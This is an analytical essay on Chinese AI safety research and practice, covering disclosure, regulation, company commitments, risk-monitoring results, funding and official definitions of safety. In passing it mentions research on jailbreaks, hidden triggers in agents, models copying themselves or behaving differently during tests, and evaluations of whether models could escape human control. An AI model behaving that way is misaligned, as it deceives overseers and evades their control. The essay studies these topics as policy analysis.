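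Companies may also have tested models privately, as China Economic Review notes, and a private test can improve a model's safety as much as a published one. But outsiders can't credit a company for tests they can't see, and a company with good results would usually want to publish them.

Chinese regulators also check chatbots before release. China Media Project explains that a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet its standards before it can legally launch. So some of the 813 models with no disclosure must have passed an official check. It's less clear how strict the checks are. In a note to its translation of the national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures when companies compete so fiercely and update their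 models so fast. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on AI treaties, quotes Concordia's own 2025 edition as calling enforcement "selective and uneven".

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, also tests models. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025), CAICT was publishing new results every quarter in 2025 but did not say which company had earned which score. The results therefore put little public pressure on companies to improve.

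Some Western companies disclose little as well. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one company each from China (DeepSeek), the United States (xAI) and Europe (Mistral), and Mistral came last. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that these three and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey. Since the reviewers relied mostly on public information, a company that disclosed little would lose marks even if it was careful in private. The index is good evidence against the view that only Chinese companies neglect safety, though the Chinese companies still scored below Anthropic, which got the highest grade. To find out how unusual 3.6% is, someone would have to count American releases in the same way.

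Another way to judge seriousness is to check whether companies keep their safety promises. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments similar to those that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that year. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though they called compliance elsewhere patchy. They added that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments. A reader commented under the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had reported in July 2025 on how they had carried out the first. If so, DeepSeek's absence means little. But a company's own account of how it kept a promise is weaker evidence than test results.

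Companies have done more since SemiAnalysis stopped counting. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from December, cites the 3.6% figure, says this is changing, and gives five examples. The table's last column is a judgement of what each step probably cost the company.

| Company | What it did | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page system card (a document on a model's tests and risks) for Hy4, with outside evaluations of frontier risks | Money, and possible embarrassment |
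| DeepSeek | Commissioned outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control | Money |
| Moonshot | Reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Part of the product |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Reviewed the security of GLM 5.3, then released its weights in stages | Time |
| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed | Perhaps nothing, since it can sell access to a closed model |

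These are the kinds of evidence sceptics ask for, and Moonshot's is the best because the company made a product less capable. Concordia AI also reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. It's hard to tell how much the companies spent or gave up for any of this, and Thorbecke herself thinks it probably won't be enough.

The papers may have had little to do with these steps. Chinese output had doubled by June 2025, more than a year before most of them, and Thorbecke credits the debate abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for an AI law. Still, companies can only commission safety tests if someone knows how to run them, so the researchers may have made it easier for companies to act once they had a reason to.

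### Have more papers meant safer models?

Concordia has some evidence on this from outside its paper database. In 2025 it launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from 15 leading Chinese and Western developers. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. Roughly, a model has a high "risk index" if it is capable of harm and has weak safeguards.

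The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These increases don't by themselves show that safety research failed, because a record high can't fall even if every new model is safer than the last. The records also cover Western models.

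The results for individual model families are more useful. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax's models became riskier and then improved on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. Chinese researchers were publishing far more safety papers during the same period.

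Tencent's WeChat AI team, for example, co-wrote one of the papers that Concordia featured in 2024, on hidden triggers in AI agents. That research has nothing to do with biology. The people who write a company's safety papers also may not train its models, so a company can easily publish good safety research and release a riskier model.

The platform also tested the models against 31 jailbreak methods. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them. Chinese researchers had been studying jailbreaks heavily since at least 2024, so Chinese companies did not lack local expertise. But many of the researchers' papers describe new attacks, which don't make a model safer until a developer fixes the weakness.

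In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. If safety papers reliably led to safer models, we might have expected the reverse, because alignment was the most common subject in the Chinese papers through 2024 and is the subject closest to loss of control. Incentives explain the result better. A company can get into trouble immediately if its chatbot helps a criminal, while loss of control still seems remote to many officials. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. But the monitoring also covers Western models, so the stagnation may not be specific to China.

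Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July 2026 and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. The previous year's increases had all been 50% or less. Models did become much more capable in 2026, but some of the jump could come from changes to the tests, so treating the two sets of results as one trend would be unwise.

The papers may still have had an effect, since Chinese models might have been less safe without them. A better test would compare the number of papers from each company with the later safety scores of its models, though there are too few companies for a precise result.

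### Money

There is no good figure for how much China spends on AI safety research. According to EconoTimes, the writer Nick Corvino argued in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Chinese donation figures can't confirm or refute this because nobody has separated out the money for AI safety. Social organisations and Red Cross bodies received an estimated 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research.

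Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A foreign nonprofit has to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through that partner's bank account. Companies that sell safety services need customers willing to pay. Corvino argues that these conditions push people towards established institutions, which would help explain why 20 of the 28 key groups are at universities.

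If Corvino is right, Chinese researchers tripled their monthly output in under two years with very little money set aside for independent work, which fits the view that papers are cheap to produce. Public money does support most Chinese universities and Shanghai AI Lab. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of Chinese organisations that do work similar to a safety institute's, describes the lab's main aims as supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus. The government may therefore be paying for a good deal of safety research without having decided to.

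### Why people write the papers

Much safety research is also product research. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's choices between answers to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly on that model. The same method can teach a chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb and to write the clear, polite emails that customers will pay for. A team that improves the method may be worried about dangerous AI or may just want a better chatbot, and its paper would look much the same either way.

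This matters most for Concordia AI's early counts, because much of the alignment work in them refined this method. If we removed every paper with an obvious commercial use, the 2023 figure might fall by more than the 2026 figure, and growth would look faster. But newer subjects have commercial uses too, since customers want AI agents that strangers can't hijack.

The Chinese papers on whether models copy themselves or behave differently during tests are harder to explain this way, because they don't obviously help anyone sell a chatbot. Fashion may partly explain them, since Western laboratories had made the subjects prominent. But a paper's motive doesn't change how useful it is for building a safer model, so doubts about motive weaken the case for seriousness much more than the case for capacity.

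In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to study the China AI Safety and Development Association. They concluded that the state backed it mainly because China wanted to take part in global discussions. The association's main job is to represent China abroad, and unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test models itself. In October 2025 the same researchers found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, which would be unusual for a body meant to change what Chinese companies do.

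China also stood to gain from having an AI safety institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that the lack of one had at least partly kept China from formally joining important technical discussions.

Singer and colleagues don't think the association is entirely for show. They say its experts seem worried about catastrophic risks, and they think a speech by Xi Jinping may show that the group is influencing China's leaders. A government can support worried scientists for diplomatic reasons and end up listening to them. Their argument also doesn't fully apply to the papers, because Chinese researchers were publishing steadily before the association existed, and most professors have more ordinary reasons to publish than helping Chinese diplomats.

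### What officials mean by safety

Alex Colville of China Media Project argues that Western observers wrongly assume "AI safety" means the same thing in Chinese documents as it does to them. His main evidence is the national standard for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

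A body involved in drafting the standard also helped write a set of sample questions that treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and said the government was working to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Those answers would count as safe under the sample questions. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 commitments had helped with the standard, so Colville thinks they probably understood "safety" in those commitments the same way.

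The standard is only one official document, but others also focus on problems far from catastrophe. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project on data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. In her talk *AI Policy in China*, Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng said that Chinese regulation had so far focused on social stability and data security. She added that if regulators became worried about frontier risks, they could address them with the same tools, such as the register of algorithms and companies' safety self-assessments.

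Colville's argument is about official language, and defenders of the paper counts can reply that Concordia uses its own definition. That definition excludes data security and doesn't depend on whether an author or official calls something 人工智能安全. This is a good reply, but the definition doesn't exclude every paper about content. It is strict about which models a paper studies and much looser about which harms, so a paper that tests a powerful chatbot for forbidden content could qualify.

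Some such papers apparently did, since forbidden content was a main subject of the early evaluations and Concordia featured FLAMES, which includes questions about values such as harmony. Concordia's published criteria don't include a way to count part of a paper, so a benchmark with 90 questions on political content and 10 on biological weapons would presumably add one to the total, just as a benchmark on biological weapons alone would.

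Jailbreak research also mixes safety with censorship, though less visibly. A trick that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may also get it to criticise the Communist Party. Chinese companies therefore have a legal reason to study jailbreaks even if they don't care about poisons, and a defence they build for censorship may block both kinds of answer.

Papers on content control probably don't explain the growth. If they really made up a fifth of the papers in both 2024 and April 2026, removing them would cut the monthly figures from 18 to about 14 and from 57 to about 46, and output would still have roughly tripled. They could account for the growth only if their share were much larger now than in 2024, and Concordia's statements about the papers' subjects suggest otherwise. Anyone could check by reading the abstracts for a single month on the companion website.

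Official usage has also broadened. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the government's AI Safety Governance Framework pairs particular risks with technical measures against them. Version 3.0, from September 2026, explicitly adds loss of control, according to Thorbecke. The director of Shanghai AI Lab chairs a standards group set up in 2026, and he used its first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", Concordia's *AI Safety in China #26* reports. One of his deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so political control is unlikely to disappear from the agenda. Thorbecke argues that this may even help, because a party obsessed with control has little reason to leave machines uncontrolled.

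In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Chinese companies aren't talking about slowing down either. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie recently said that self-improving AI systems would require international cooperation to keep everyone safe. Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training".
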